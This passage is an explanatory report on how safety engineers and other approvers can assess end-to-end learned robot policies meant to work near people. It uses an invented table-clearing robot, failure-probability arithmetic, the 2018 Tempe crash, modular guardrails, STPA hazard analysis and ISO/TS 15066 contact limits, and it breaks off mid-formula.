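# Trusting end-to-end learned robots around people when there are no modules to inspect

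## The robots in question and how they are built

A robot that works near people has to turn sensor data into motion many times a second without hitting anyone. For most of the history of robotics, engineers built the software for this from separate parts, each with a specified job, an approach called modular decomposition. One part found objects and people in the camera image, another planned a path, and a third drove the motors. Since about 2023, a growing number of developers have replaced most of those parts with an end-to-end policy, a single trained network that maps sensor data and instructions to robot motion with no hand-specified intermediate results. The best-known kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which builds on a vision-language model, a network already trained on a large number of images and text from the internet.

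Before such a robot works beside people, someone has to approve it, such as a safety engineer at the manufacturer or the manager of a care home. They can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An argument that a robot is safe in a fenced cell does not show that the same robot is safe next to an armchair. A safety case is about trustworthiness, which is how far the robot deserves trust. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the robot, and it can easily change when trustworthiness does not. For example, a resident who has watched a robot clear her table for three months may come to trust it more and stop moving her hand out of its way, even though the robot is no more trustworthy than it was on the first day.

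The example throughout this report is an invented robot, and its figures don't describe any real product. It has wheels and one arm, and it clears a table beside a seated person. It does 60 tasks over four hours a day, or one every four minutes. A fleet of 500 does 30,000 tasks in 2,000 robot-hours each day. The arm moves at up to 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in a further 0.3 s. At full speed, the gripper travels 0.10 m before it begins to brake and, if it slows evenly, another 0.15 m before it stops. The total, 0.25 m, is roughly the distance between a mug and the hand of the person who has just put it down.

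### One task through the classical stack

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), sums up the classical arrangement, or "stack", as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Suppose the seated person asks the hypothetical robot to clear the table, and there is a mug near her right arm.

Perception software turns the camera image into a list of objects and their positions, such as a mug 0.62 m in front of the robot's base and a person's forearm 0.25 m to the right of the mug. A tracker compares successive lists and adds a velocity for each object, perhaps 0.2 m/s towards the mug for the forearm. Planning software uses this estimate to pick the next step, which is to lift the mug into a tray. It then computes a trajectory that keeps every point of the robot's arm at least a set distance from the forearm. The trajectory is a series of joint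 angles, each with a time. Finally, the controller compares the trajectory with the measured joint angles and adjusts the motors to reduce any difference.

Each of these handovers is a module boundary, where one part passes another a result with a defined meaning, such as a person's position in metres. An engineer can log that position and check it with a tape measure.

In practice, the parts run at the same time and at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a small drone on which object detection runs at about 30 Hz (30 times a second), the three-dimensional map updates at about 2 Hz, the planner runs at about 10 Hz and the flight controller at about 200 Hz. Each part uses the latest results available, some of which are half a second old. So even a fully modular robot acts on a picture of the room pieced together from different moments, though each piece can at least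 carry a time stamp.

### The same task through a vision-language-action model

A VLA receives the camera images, the words "clear the table" and the robot's readings of its own joints, and it returns motion. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

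Here $I_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the joint readings. The policy outputs an action chunk $A_t$, a short sequence of $H$ future motions, all at once. For an arm, each motion $a$ is typically a few numbers that specify where the gripper should go next, how it should turn and how wide it should open.

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how encoders convert the image, the sentence and the joint readings into vectors, a large pretrained network combines them, and a final stage turns the result into actions. The final stage takes two main forms. RT-2, the 2023 model whose developers introduced the term VLA, divides the range of each movement into bins and predicts a bin the way a language model predicts the next word. Most recent arm models instead use diffusion or flow matching, which starts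 from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a smooth chunk of actions. This suits tasks with more than one good answer, such as going to the left or the right of a vase. It also means the same image can produce a different motion on a second try.

These robots learn mostly by imitation. People operate robots by remote control (teleoperation), and the network learns to reproduce their recorded actions. Physical Intelligence trained π0, a widely used vision-language-action model (VLA), on about 10,000 hours of these recordings.

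Chunks exist partly because large models are slow. Many VLAs run at a few hertz, while an arm needs commands tens of times a second. GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, takes 64 milliseconds on a data-centre processor to compute 16 actions, which last about 130 milliseconds at 120 actions a second. With the same figures, the invented robot's gripper would travel 13 cm at full speed based on a single observation of the table. A robot that waits for each new chunk keeps stopping and starting, so developers have the model compute the next chunk while the current one runs. One such method, real-time chunking, fixes the actions that will run before the new chunk is ready, so the policy cannot change them if the seated person reaches for her mug in that interval.

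The network may well compute something equivalent to the forearm's position, but no engineer has specified where, in what units, or whether it must do so at all. The boundary between the network and the low-level controller usually remains. Kadam and Parsa note that VLAs for arms generally output gripper poses, and those for mobile robots output velocities or waypoints, which a separate controller then executes. An "end-to-end" network on a wheeled robot with one arm therefore tends not to command the motors directly.

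### Mixed designs and the boundaries they keep

Most of the 22 main models that Kadam and Parsa compare are still single networks. But a model big enough to interpret an unfamiliar request tends to be slow, so some developers, including makers of humanoids, split the work between a slow reasoning model and a fast action policy. The information passed between the two varies a good deal, and it matters more to an approver than the number of networks.

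*Helix*, the Californian company Figure's account of its first humanoid VLA, describes a system of two models. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model runs at 7 to 9 Hz and condenses the scene and the instruction into a single vector. A much smaller policy reads that vector along with fresh camera images and moves the upper body at 200 Hz. Figure trained the two jointly, so errors in the motion adjusted both models, reaching the slow one through the vector. The vector therefore came to hold whatever helps the arm move correctly, and the training did not require any part of it to be meaningful to a person. An engineer could read the vector as it passes between the models, but this connection is not a module boundary in the sense above.

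Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents the successor, which adds a third layer. The middle policy now outputs target angles for every joint in the body, again at 200 Hz, and a learned whole-body controller turns them into actuator commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot upright. Figure trained this controller in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and says it replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Joint angles do have a defined meaning, so there is a real boundary between the middle policy and the controller, even though both are trained networks. But the controller senses only the robot's own joints and the motion of its base, so it can keep the robot from falling without detecting that a person is nearby.

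Other designs pass words between models. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a design with two separately trained models, in which a small language model breaks the request into simple instructions and a VLA turns each one into an eight-step trajectory. Anyone can read an instruction such as "move to the mug", but it does not fully determine what the arm will do, because the VLA also receives the camera image and the original request. The instruction also gives no position for the forearm. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) raise the related objection that a single step of reasoning in text can span many action chunks and be only weakly connected to the motion needed now. This objection applies equally to embodied chain of thought, where one policy generates text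 about the scene and its plan before it acts.

A different approach appeared in October 2026, when *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) showed Google's general-purpose model controlling a four-legged Spot robot with an arm, after practice with a simulated pedal bin that the model had built. According to Kadam and Parsa, the Gemini 4 models control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. An engineer can read this code, but would have little time to do so if the model wrote a new program for each task. Google has not published the method, so it is hard to say how much of the old stack this brings back.

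### Why developers moved away from modules

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise of VLAs to the brittleness of modular pipelines and the hope that VLAs will generalise as broadly as large pretrained models do elsewhere. For example, if the detector in a modular table-clearing robot has no category for a crumpled napkin, the planner receives no information about it, and the robot will leave it on the table however good the planner is.

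End-to-end learning is also meant to reduce the work of adding new behaviours. Figure says that each one used to take either hours of programming by people with doctorates or thousands of demonstrations, which is unworkable in a home full of objects that nobody has listed. A pretrained model already has some of the missing knowledge. For example, when asked for "the desert item", Figure's robot picked up a toy cactus. A humanoid also has to coordinate walking with grasping, because lifting an object shifts its balance and a step changes its reach. Figure says that separate controllers for the two forced the robot to walk, stop, steady itself, grasp and walk again. This argument for a single model is much weaker for a robot on wheels, because the weight of a mug barely affects its base.

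These reasons come from companies with a product to sell, and the measured comparisons are more mixed. Kadam and Parsa report a comparison on a humanoid in which a system called WholeBodyVLA succeeded in 78.0% of trials and a modular baseline in 64.0%. The strongest competing VLA did worse than the modular baseline, succeeding in 56.7%. WholeBodyVLA itself pairs a VLA with a separate learned policy for moving the body.

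Generalisation is the main attraction of these policies, but it is also where the evidence is most troubling. The difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Kadam and Parsa describe a test of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, which succeed more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. Moving the objects slightly from their training positions reduced both models' success rates to 0%. A later model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. These are simulations, and a larger or more varied training set may well help, but a mug a few centimetres from its usual place is about the mildest change a robot would face at a real table.

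### Where such robots work in December 2026

Fang and Duan (2026) write in *MolmoAct2*, "Today's systems fall short for real-world deployment". They were introducing their own model, which is meant to do better, but the record in homes so far supports that assessment.

In the largest published home trial, reported in September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes where the robots had never been trained. Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот*, a Bulgarian news report, gives 237 successes in 420 attempts (56%) at making beds, folding towels and putting away toys. Only fully completed tasks counted. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives a success rate of 9% for a model without the company's pretraining on human behaviour. At the 56% rate, the invented robot would leave 26 of its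 60 daily tasks unfinished. Most of these failures would be harmless, such as a half-folded towel, but the score doesn't measure how close the arm came to anyone.

NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X that private buyers can order, is designed to combine autonomy with teleoperation. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the first owners' robots will do only basic chores on their own. For anything else, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset, and lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee is connected. At an early press trial, a person controlled every movement, and the robot still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water. 1X planned its first US deliveries for 2026. Anyone approving a robot like this has to assess both the learned policy and the human operator, whose sessions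 also produce training data for the policy.

Robots have longer records in factories, where conditions are easier. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's previous model placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours in 2025. Market Business News reports that the pilot used additional safety barriers and partitions, so those hours provide little evidence about a robot within reach of a seated person. BMW announced a further project in June 2026. The newer Figure 03 is to sort incoming components into the order needed for assembly, according to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*.

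There is little evidence about end-to-end robots in public places. Delivery robots and driverless cars already share streets with people, but their presence does not show that they run on end-to-end policies. In one research trial that Kadam and Parsa report, a wheeled robot controlled by a VLA on a remote computer reached its goal among pedestrians without collision 85% of the time; the other 15% may have been collisions or failures to arrive. Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks to guests at a company event in October 2024. Remote operators controlled some of their actions, Dir.bg reports, and Tesla did not tell the guests this during the show.

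## What module boundaries give the people who must approve a robot

The idea of dividing a system at well-chosen boundaries comes from software engineering. In his 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, David Parnas argued that each module should hide one design decision that is likely to change, such as how the program stores its data, rather than simply correspond to a step in the processing. Other modules would then depend only on a stable interface, so programmers could rewrite one module without touching the others, and a newcomer could study them one at a time. The classical robot stack is divided by processing step, so it isn't a strict example of Parnas's method, but its interfaces offer many of the same benefits.

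### Five uses of a boundary

Someone who has to approve the table-clearing robot can use its module boundaries in five ways. The first is to test a module against its own specification. Suppose the person detector's specification requires it to report the position of any forearm within a metre of the gripper, accurate to 3 cm, in at least 999 of every 1,000 approaches. A test team can check this with volunteers and a tape measure while the arm is switched off.

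A boundary also lets engineers check intermediate values while the robot works. The detector runs at 30 Hz, so a forearm that appears to move 0.4 m from one image to the next would be travelling at 12 m/s, far faster than anyone reaches for a mug. A simple rule can stop the robot's arm whenever the detector outputs a jump like that.

When something goes wrong, the same values help engineers locate the fault. Suppose the gripper brushes the resident's sleeve. If the logged distance between her forearm and the mug was 0.25 m but the video shows 0.10 m, the fault is in perception. If the logged position was right and the trajectory passed too close to her arm, the fault is in planning. Without modules, engineers have to look for the cause in other ways, such as re-running the policy on altered images.

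Boundaries also let the approver accept a change to one part without re-approving the rest. If a new detector meets the old specification, the approver can keep the test results for the planner. But this works only if the specification covers everything the planner relies on. For example, the old detector may have placed every forearm 2 cm too close to the gripper, and an engineer may have trimmed the planner's safety margin to compensate without recording the change. A more accurate detector would then make the robot less safe.

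Finally, an approver can combine evidence about the parts into a claim about the whole. This can save a lot of testing, but it depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

### Combining failure rates

Suppose the person detector misses 1 approach in 1,000, where an approach means that the seated person's hand comes near the moving arm. The robot also has a backup stop, which halts the arm when a separate proximity sensor detects something close to the gripper. It fails 1 time in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the probability that both occur in the same approach is

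$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7},$$

or 1 in 10 million. With one approach per task, the fleet of 500 robots has 30,000 approaches a day, so both would fail together about once every 11 months.

Now suppose that a tenth of the detector's misses have a cause that also blinds the backup, such as low sun shining through a window into both sensors. The probability becomes

$$10^{-3} \times 0.1 = 10^{-4},$$

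or 1 in 10,000, which is three times a day across the fleet. The detector still misses 1 approach in 1,000 and the backup still fails 1 time in 10,000. Separate tests of the two parts would therefore give the same results in both cases, although one fleet is a thousand times more dangerous than the other.

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) uses this kind of calculation to make a general argument for modules. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems. They begin with an end-to-end system that should fail with probability at most $\epsilon$. If its true failure rate is $2\epsilon$, a tester expects to see the first failure after about $1/(2\epsilon)$ examples. Telling a system that meets the target from one that fails twice as often therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$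 examples.

Modules can reduce this number if an accident requires several failures $z_1, \dots, z_T$ at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a failure $c$-approximately independent of the earlier ones if those make it at most $c$ times as likely. Then

$$P(\text{accident}) \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t).$$

In their example, three failures each have a probability of about one in a million and $c$ is 1.1, which gives a bound of about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. By their formula, roughly 16 million examples without a failure would support the three individual rates at 95% confidence. Validating an end-to-end system to the same level would take on the order of $10^{18}$ examples.

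The whole saving depends on $c$. In the sunlit room, the backup fails in 1 of every 10 detector misses instead of 1 in 10,000, so $c$ is 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that $c$ is low because a car in a dangerous position is close by and so easier to detect. At a table, a hand near the gripper may be harder to detect, because the robot's own arm can hide it from the camera.

Measuring $c$ in normal operation would take as many approaches as testing both parts together. To confirm that the backup fails in only about 1 in 10,000 detector misses, engineers would need at least 10,000 misses, and so about 10 million approaches. But the boundary lets them collect misses more easily by running the detector on recorded video, and then test the backup under the same conditions.

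Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also claim that modules can reduce the data needed for training. Later theory on models that generate text step by step gives this claim mixed support. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of models, the number of examples need not grow with the number of steps if the training data include the correct intermediate steps. If the data include only final answers, it can grow in proportion to the number of steps. But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which learning the single step takes many examples and learning the end-to-end task takes none, because every candidate step leads to the same final answer. These results don't change the approver's problem, because someone who can only count a policy's failures still needs about $1/\epsilon$ trials, however easily the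 policy learned its task.

The bound for a complete system has one more term, the probability that the system fails even though every module worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this probability is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. But a system whose modules all work can also fail because of how they interact.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system, in which separate functions detected objects, classified them, predicted their paths and planned the car's motion. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 m away. The system classified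 her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly.

*Blind Spot*, an account of the crash from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the system reset its tracking each time it reclassified the pedestrian, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still. Moments later it classified her as a moving bicycle and abandoned that plan. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking just to soften a crash. The system relied on the human operator to take over, but the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone.

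The system had detected the woman in time, so a test that scored the detector only on finding pedestrians would have counted this as a success. The fault was in how the parts connected, because a new label erased the history needed to predict her path. The table-clearing robot could fail the same way. When the resident's hand closes around her mug, the detector might relabel the hand as "mug". If the tracker then restarts with no velocity, the planner will treat a moving hand as a stationary object.

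Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of redundancy. The remaining layer was the operator, and her failure was not independent of the automation. The investigators described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Multiplying the system's failure rate by an alert driver's would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk.

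After the crash, the module boundaries let investigators read the sequence of labels and their times from the recorded data. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the board its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and triggered controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This claim comes from a developer that already knew the details of the crash, but it is precise and concerns a particular fault.

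### Separate safeguards around the policy

Some defenders of modularity want boundaries inside the software that chooses the robot's motion. Others would accept an end-to-end policy there, as long as the mechanisms that check it are separate.

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots using foundation models (large pretrained networks, including those inside VLAs) need a separate safety guardrail. The guardrail monitors the robot for risk and can change or block its actions, and every command must pass through it before reaching the motors.

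The guardrail is modular in two senses. External modularity means that it shares no parameters or training objectives with the model it monitors, and as little training data as possible, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. This is meant to keep $c$ low in the arithmetic above. Internal modularity means that the guardrail consists of parts with explicit interfaces, each handling a different kind of failure. A "decision gate" rejects unsuitable plans, such as taking away a glass that the resident is still drinking from. An "action gate" enforces physical limits on each command, such as a minimum distance from her hand, and so acts as a safety filter.

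Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that training safe behaviour into the model itself, as some researchers propose, improves typical behaviour but leaves no outside mechanism to stop the arm when the model fails in an unfamiliar situation. They also object to relying on one kind of external safeguard, as others do. A physical filter can prevent a collision but cannot detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. A language model that judges plans may detect the danger, but it can make errors of its own and cannot guarantee safe motion. Methods that learn a person's preferences cannot enforce a limit when they have inferred those preferences incorrectly.

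These replies show that each approach leaves gaps, but not that a modular guardrail is the only way to close them. The work is a position paper and supports its design with worked examples instead of experiments. In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A strict decision gate would reject the plan and leave the robot holding the pan. The proposed gates would instead share information, so that the robot stays 1.0 m from the child and puts the pan down somewhere farther away. For an ordinary collision risk, the distance would be 0.3 m. This is a sensible response, but the more information the gates share, the more easily one error can affect both. The paper also acknowledges that a guardrail built on a foundation model may have learned from the same data as the policy and fail along with it.

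End-to-end policies are also harder to safeguard because the guardrail monitors explicit outputs, such as candidate plans, trajectories and motor commands, and uses a model's internal vectors only if the developer exposes them. When a VLA outputs only action chunks, the action gate can check the command, but the decision gate has no plan to check. A 130-millisecond chunk reveals little about whether the robot is about to take the resident's glass. Even separate safeguards therefore work better when the policy has at least one readable boundary.

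### Boundaries inside the policy

The most practical case for a modular policy comes from a motor factory. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that inserts and solders three cables on each electric motor. Conventional software orders the steps and replays fixed motions, and learned controllers handle only the grasping, insertion and soldering. Working without a fence on a live production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot produced 108 motors and completed 322 of 324 cable operations. The developers, at the Korean company Neuromeka, had to introduce the automation in stages and be able to debug it, so they concluded that purely end-to-end policies are "difficult to validate in practice".

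This is a judgement from experience, since the team never trained a single end-to-end policy for the whole job. To do so, an operator would have had to demonstrate more than five minutes of precise work without a pause. The team did fine-tune the VLA π0.5 on the separate subtasks, where it did worse than their own controllers, which succeeded in over 99% of 150 trials per task. But each method had less than 20 minutes of data per task, which favours controllers with built-in knowledge of the job. The VLA might have caught up with more data.

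The two failures on the production line are more informative for an approver. In both, the cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent and then snapped in. The vibration briefly left it fully inserted, so a learned success detector signalled completion and the scheduler ended the step. The cable then settled only partway in. The engineers could trace both failures to the success signal because it was a logged value with a defined meaning. They later added a rule that the signal must last half a second, which didn't require retraining any controller. The rule caught every such failure they induced in later tests.

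The module boundary made the fault easy to find and fix, but the fault also occurred there, as in Tempe. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues then reused the same success detector to recognise failed solder joints, and it detected 78% of them in staged trials. Because two checks now relied on the same network, an error in it could weaken both.

A module can also be opaque. The factory robot's safety monitor, for example, is a single neural network that converts laser measurements into a map of occupied space. Its developers present it as a prototype without safety certification. An engineer can compare the map with where people are standing, but cannot trace how the network produced it or tell which untested scene would make it miss a person. The person detector in a modular table-clearing robot would probably have the same weakness, so engineers could measure its errors at the module boundary but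 not predict them.

The classic evidence against fixed interfaces comes from *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015), which compared three ways of connecting vision to control on a PR2 research robot. In the most modular design, a network first learned to estimate the target's position, and the controller then learned to act on that estimate. In the intermediate design, the controller received visual features from inside that pretrained network instead of its final estimate. In the end-to-end design, vision and control were trained together. The table gives success rates with the targets in their training positions, over 18 to 45 trials per task.

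| Task | Position estimate | Pretrained features | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a coat hanger | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Fitting a block into a shape cube | 0% | 70.4% | 96.3% |
| Fitting a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 8.9% | 62.2% | 91.1% |
| Screwing on a bottle cap | not reported | 55.6% | 88.9% |

The position estimate was accurate to about 1 cm, but many tasks had tolerances of a few millimetres. Most of the loss came from reducing the image to one imprecise position, since the controller did much better with the richer features. Joint training improved performance further. A more precise sensor might have narrowed the gap, although Levine and colleagues note that millimetre accuracy is difficult even with calibrated cameras.

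A 1 cm error ruins an attempt to fit a block into a hole, but it matters much less when the gripper must stay 25 cm from someone's forearm. The experiment is therefore a good argument against forcing a grasping policy to work from estimated object positions, but a weak one against having a separate module that reports where people are.

Supporters of end-to-end learning also argue more broadly that any fixed interface discards information. Gammelli and colleagues describe the hope that end-to-end systems will capture complex interactions that are hard to model by hand. For example, a planner that receives only the position and speed of a forearm cannot use the fact that the resident is looking at her mug. The Tempe crash partly supports this argument, because the system discarded evidence of the woman's movement as its labels for her changed. But a modular system that kept its tracking history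 would also have preserved that evidence, and the crash does not show that an end-to-end network would have braked.

A boundary can also be only partly readable. The factory's insertion controller receives the image coordinates of the target hole, which an engineer can check, and a small crop of the image around the hole, which preserves fine detail. The controller works with a clearance of only 0.3 to 0.6 mm. But checking the coordinates covers only part of what it uses, and whatever it learns from the crop is as hard to inspect as anything in an end-to-end policy.

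### When only the safeguards are separate

Suppose the manufacturer puts a vision-language-action (VLA) policy in the table-clearing robot and keeps the person detector and backup stop as separate safeguards. The approver can still test both safeguards against their specifications, but can test the policy only as a whole. During operation, engineers can check the detected forearm position and the commanded motion, but nothing in between. After an accident, investigators can tell from the log that the policy commanded a dangerous motion and that the safeguards failed to block it, but not why the policy commanded it.

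The approver can still multiply failure rates, because an injury from a collision now requires both a dangerous command and a failure of the safeguards. This again assumes that the two failures are independent. If the detector uses the same camera as the VLA, glare that hides a forearm from one may also hide it from the other.

Updates are only partly easier to approve. The tests of the safeguards remain valid when the manufacturer installs a new policy, but the new policy may reach past people more often, or from angles where the detector performs badly. The combined failure rate can then rise even though neither safeguard has changed.

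Some harms also fall outside both safeguards' specifications. If the robot tips a cup of hot tea towards the resident while its arm stays at the required distance, she can be scalded even if the detector and the backup stop both work perfectly. To rule that out, the approver needs either another safeguard or evidence about the policy itself.

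## Setting the requirement for a robot that works among people

Before an approver can judge evidence about the table-clearing robot, someone has to write down what the evidence must show. A care home manager may only want a robot that is "predictable enough" to work beside residents. That phrase can mean at least four things, and a robot can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

### Four claims behind "predictable enough"

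The manager may mean that harmful events are rarer than a stated rate, such as one injury needing treatment per million robot-hours. At that rate, the example fleet, which runs 2,000 robot-hours a day, would injure someone about every 500 days. The evidence is either a count of harmful events in conditions like those of real use or a calculation from the safeguards' failure rates. The approver has to define "injury" and choose a unit of exposure before anyone starts counting. Supporting a claim of a lower rate takes more test hours.

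A different claim is that the robot's motion always stays within stated limits, for example that the gripper never exceeds 0.25 m/s within half a metre of a person. Counting safe hours cannot prove this. Engineers have to show that some mechanism enforces the limit for every command the policy could issue, and then test that mechanism. They don't need to know why the policy chose a command, but they do have to assume, for example, that the sensors detect the person and the brakes work as measured. The claim also covers only the quantities that are limited, which in this example is the gripper's speed near a person.

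The manager may also want people nearby to be able to anticipate the robot's movements. If a resident expects the gripper to go straight to the mug and it swings round the teapot first, she may reach into its path. Researchers in human-robot interaction use "predictability" in this narrower sense, to mean how well the motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Evidence of this predictability has to come from people similar to the residents in age, eyesight and experience of robots. The robot's engineers are poor substitutes because they have watched it for months.

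Finally, engineers may claim that failures come with a warning. The invented robot needs 0.4 s to react and stop, so an alarm 0.2 s before a collision is too late to prevent it. To support this claim, engineers need recordings of failures, including ones they caused deliberately, to measure how often the alarm came in time. They also need recordings of normal work to count false alarms. False alarms in 5% of tasks would interrupt each robot three times a day, and staff would probably learn to ignore them.

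For a robot beside a frail person, a limit on motion is the best place to start, because engineers can check most of it before the robot works near anyone. The approver has to work out how the robot could hurt someone before choosing what to limit.

### Hazard analysis without software modules

Many traditional hazard analysis methods list a system's components and work out what happens when each one fails. With a VLA, the list contains a single large item, the policy, and knowing that it can fail by commanding the wrong motion doesn't help anyone write a requirement.

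System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, starts from the harm instead. It treats an accident as a control problem, in which a command is unsafe in its context even if no part has broken. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to a warehouse robot that carries goods at up to 2.0 m/s among human workers. Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented the work at an MIT workshop in March 2026 as a proposed framework still in development. The robot's software is modular, so the example is a useful test of how much of the method depends on modules.

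The analysis has four steps. In the first, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and a constraint for each hazard. Negri's losses are injury to a worker, damage to the warehouse and lost working time. One hazard is a robot moving fast near people, and its constraint limits the robot to 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m.

For the table-clearing robot, the losses might be an injured resident, broken crockery and an uncleared table. One hazard is a gripper that is too close to the resident to stop in time. The constraint is that their separation must exceed the 0.25 m stopping distance plus the distance her hand can travel in 0.4 s, which is another 0.08 m at 0.2 m/s. Other hazards are a gripper that presses her hand against the table and an open cup of hot tea moving beside her. Neither safeguard's specification covers the tea.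 Analysts who start from the scald will find this gap before anyone is burned, but they could easily miss it if they start from the existing safeguards.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system, and what feedback comes back. In the table-clearing robot, the resident gives an instruction, the policy sends action chunks to the low-level controller, and the controller drives the motors. The person detector and the backup stop can override the policy, and staff can press a stop button. The entire VLA is a single box, and analysts do not have to divide it. The diagram can still reveal problems, as in the warehouse design, where Negri found that the human operator received only periodic logs and that the local safety logic could only switch between normal operation and an emergency stop.

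Next, the analysts examine each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- Nobody gives the command when it is needed. For example, the backup stop does not halt the arm as the resident's hand approaches.
- Giving the command creates the hazard, as when the policy moves the gripper to the mug just as she grasps it.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. A new action chunk that would turn the arm away might arrive after the arm has hit her.
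- The command ends too soon or lasts too long. A stop that keeps the gripper closed on her sleeve would be an example.

Negri lists nine unsafe commands for the warehouse robot. Six concern stopping, slowing down or starting again, and apply to any moving robot. The other three are a missing instruction from the path planner to change route and two faulty updates from the perception module. An end-to-end robot has no handovers between modules, so its list would not include those three. The errors behind them, such as confidently mistaking a person for something else, would instead appear in the fourth step as causes of dangerous motion.

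In that last step, analysts look for the causes of each unsafe command. Most of Negri's scenarios involve no broken hardware. In one, workers wear yellow vests that differ from the clothing in the training data. In another, a gradual change in the colour of the lighting lowers the perception system's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. In a third, 15 people and 8 robots are in view, and delays that are each within specification add up to 116 milliseconds. Negri gives no measurements to support these figures, but similar problems could arise at a table, where the resident's white cardigan might blend into a white tablecloth.

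Negri traces many of the unsafe commands to a controller whose "process model", its internal picture of its surroundings, no longer matches reality. Because a VLA has no modules, it has no such picture to log, so "the policy did not register her hand" is only a hypothesis. Engineers could test it by changing the colour of the sleeve and repeating the reach.

Each cause then leads to a checkable requirement. The warehouse robot must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside its braking distance in at least 95% of cases, and must never take longer than 150 milliseconds. For the table-clearing robot, the backup stop might have to halt the arm within 0.4 seconds of a hand coming too close, including in low sun and when the resident is wearing white.

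STPA doesn't supply the probabilities that a requirement may need. Negri sets a target of detecting at least 98% of hazards over 50,000 scenarios, which would still allow up to 1,000 misses. Whether that is good enough depends on how often such scenarios occur and what else would prevent an injury. Negri also concludes that the proposed design satisfies all eight of its requirements, but this isn't a test result, because Amazon had not yet scheduled the first pilot of 10 robots.

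### How hard the robot may press or strike

A robot that works within reach of a seated person will probably touch her at some point, so the requirement must limit how hard. The best-known limits on force and pressure for each region of the body come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots working alongside people. The table shows the force limit and the lowest pressure limit for each region when the robot clamps a person against something, such as a tabletop.

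| Body region | Force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 |
| Neck | 150 | 140 |
| Chest | 140 | 120 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 190 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 180 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190 |

The specification doubles the limits for a brief impact after which the person can move away freely, except on the head and face. The robot has to meet both the force and the pressure limit. If a gripper's edge touches the resident's hand over half a square centimetre, it reaches the pressure limit at 95 N, below the force limit of 140 N. A rounded, padded gripper can therefore press harder than a sharp one and stay within the limits.

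The specification also has a simple model that turns a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body region as a spring of stiffness $k$ between the mass of that region, $m_H$, and the effective moving mass of the robot, $m_R$. The highest permissible relative speed is then

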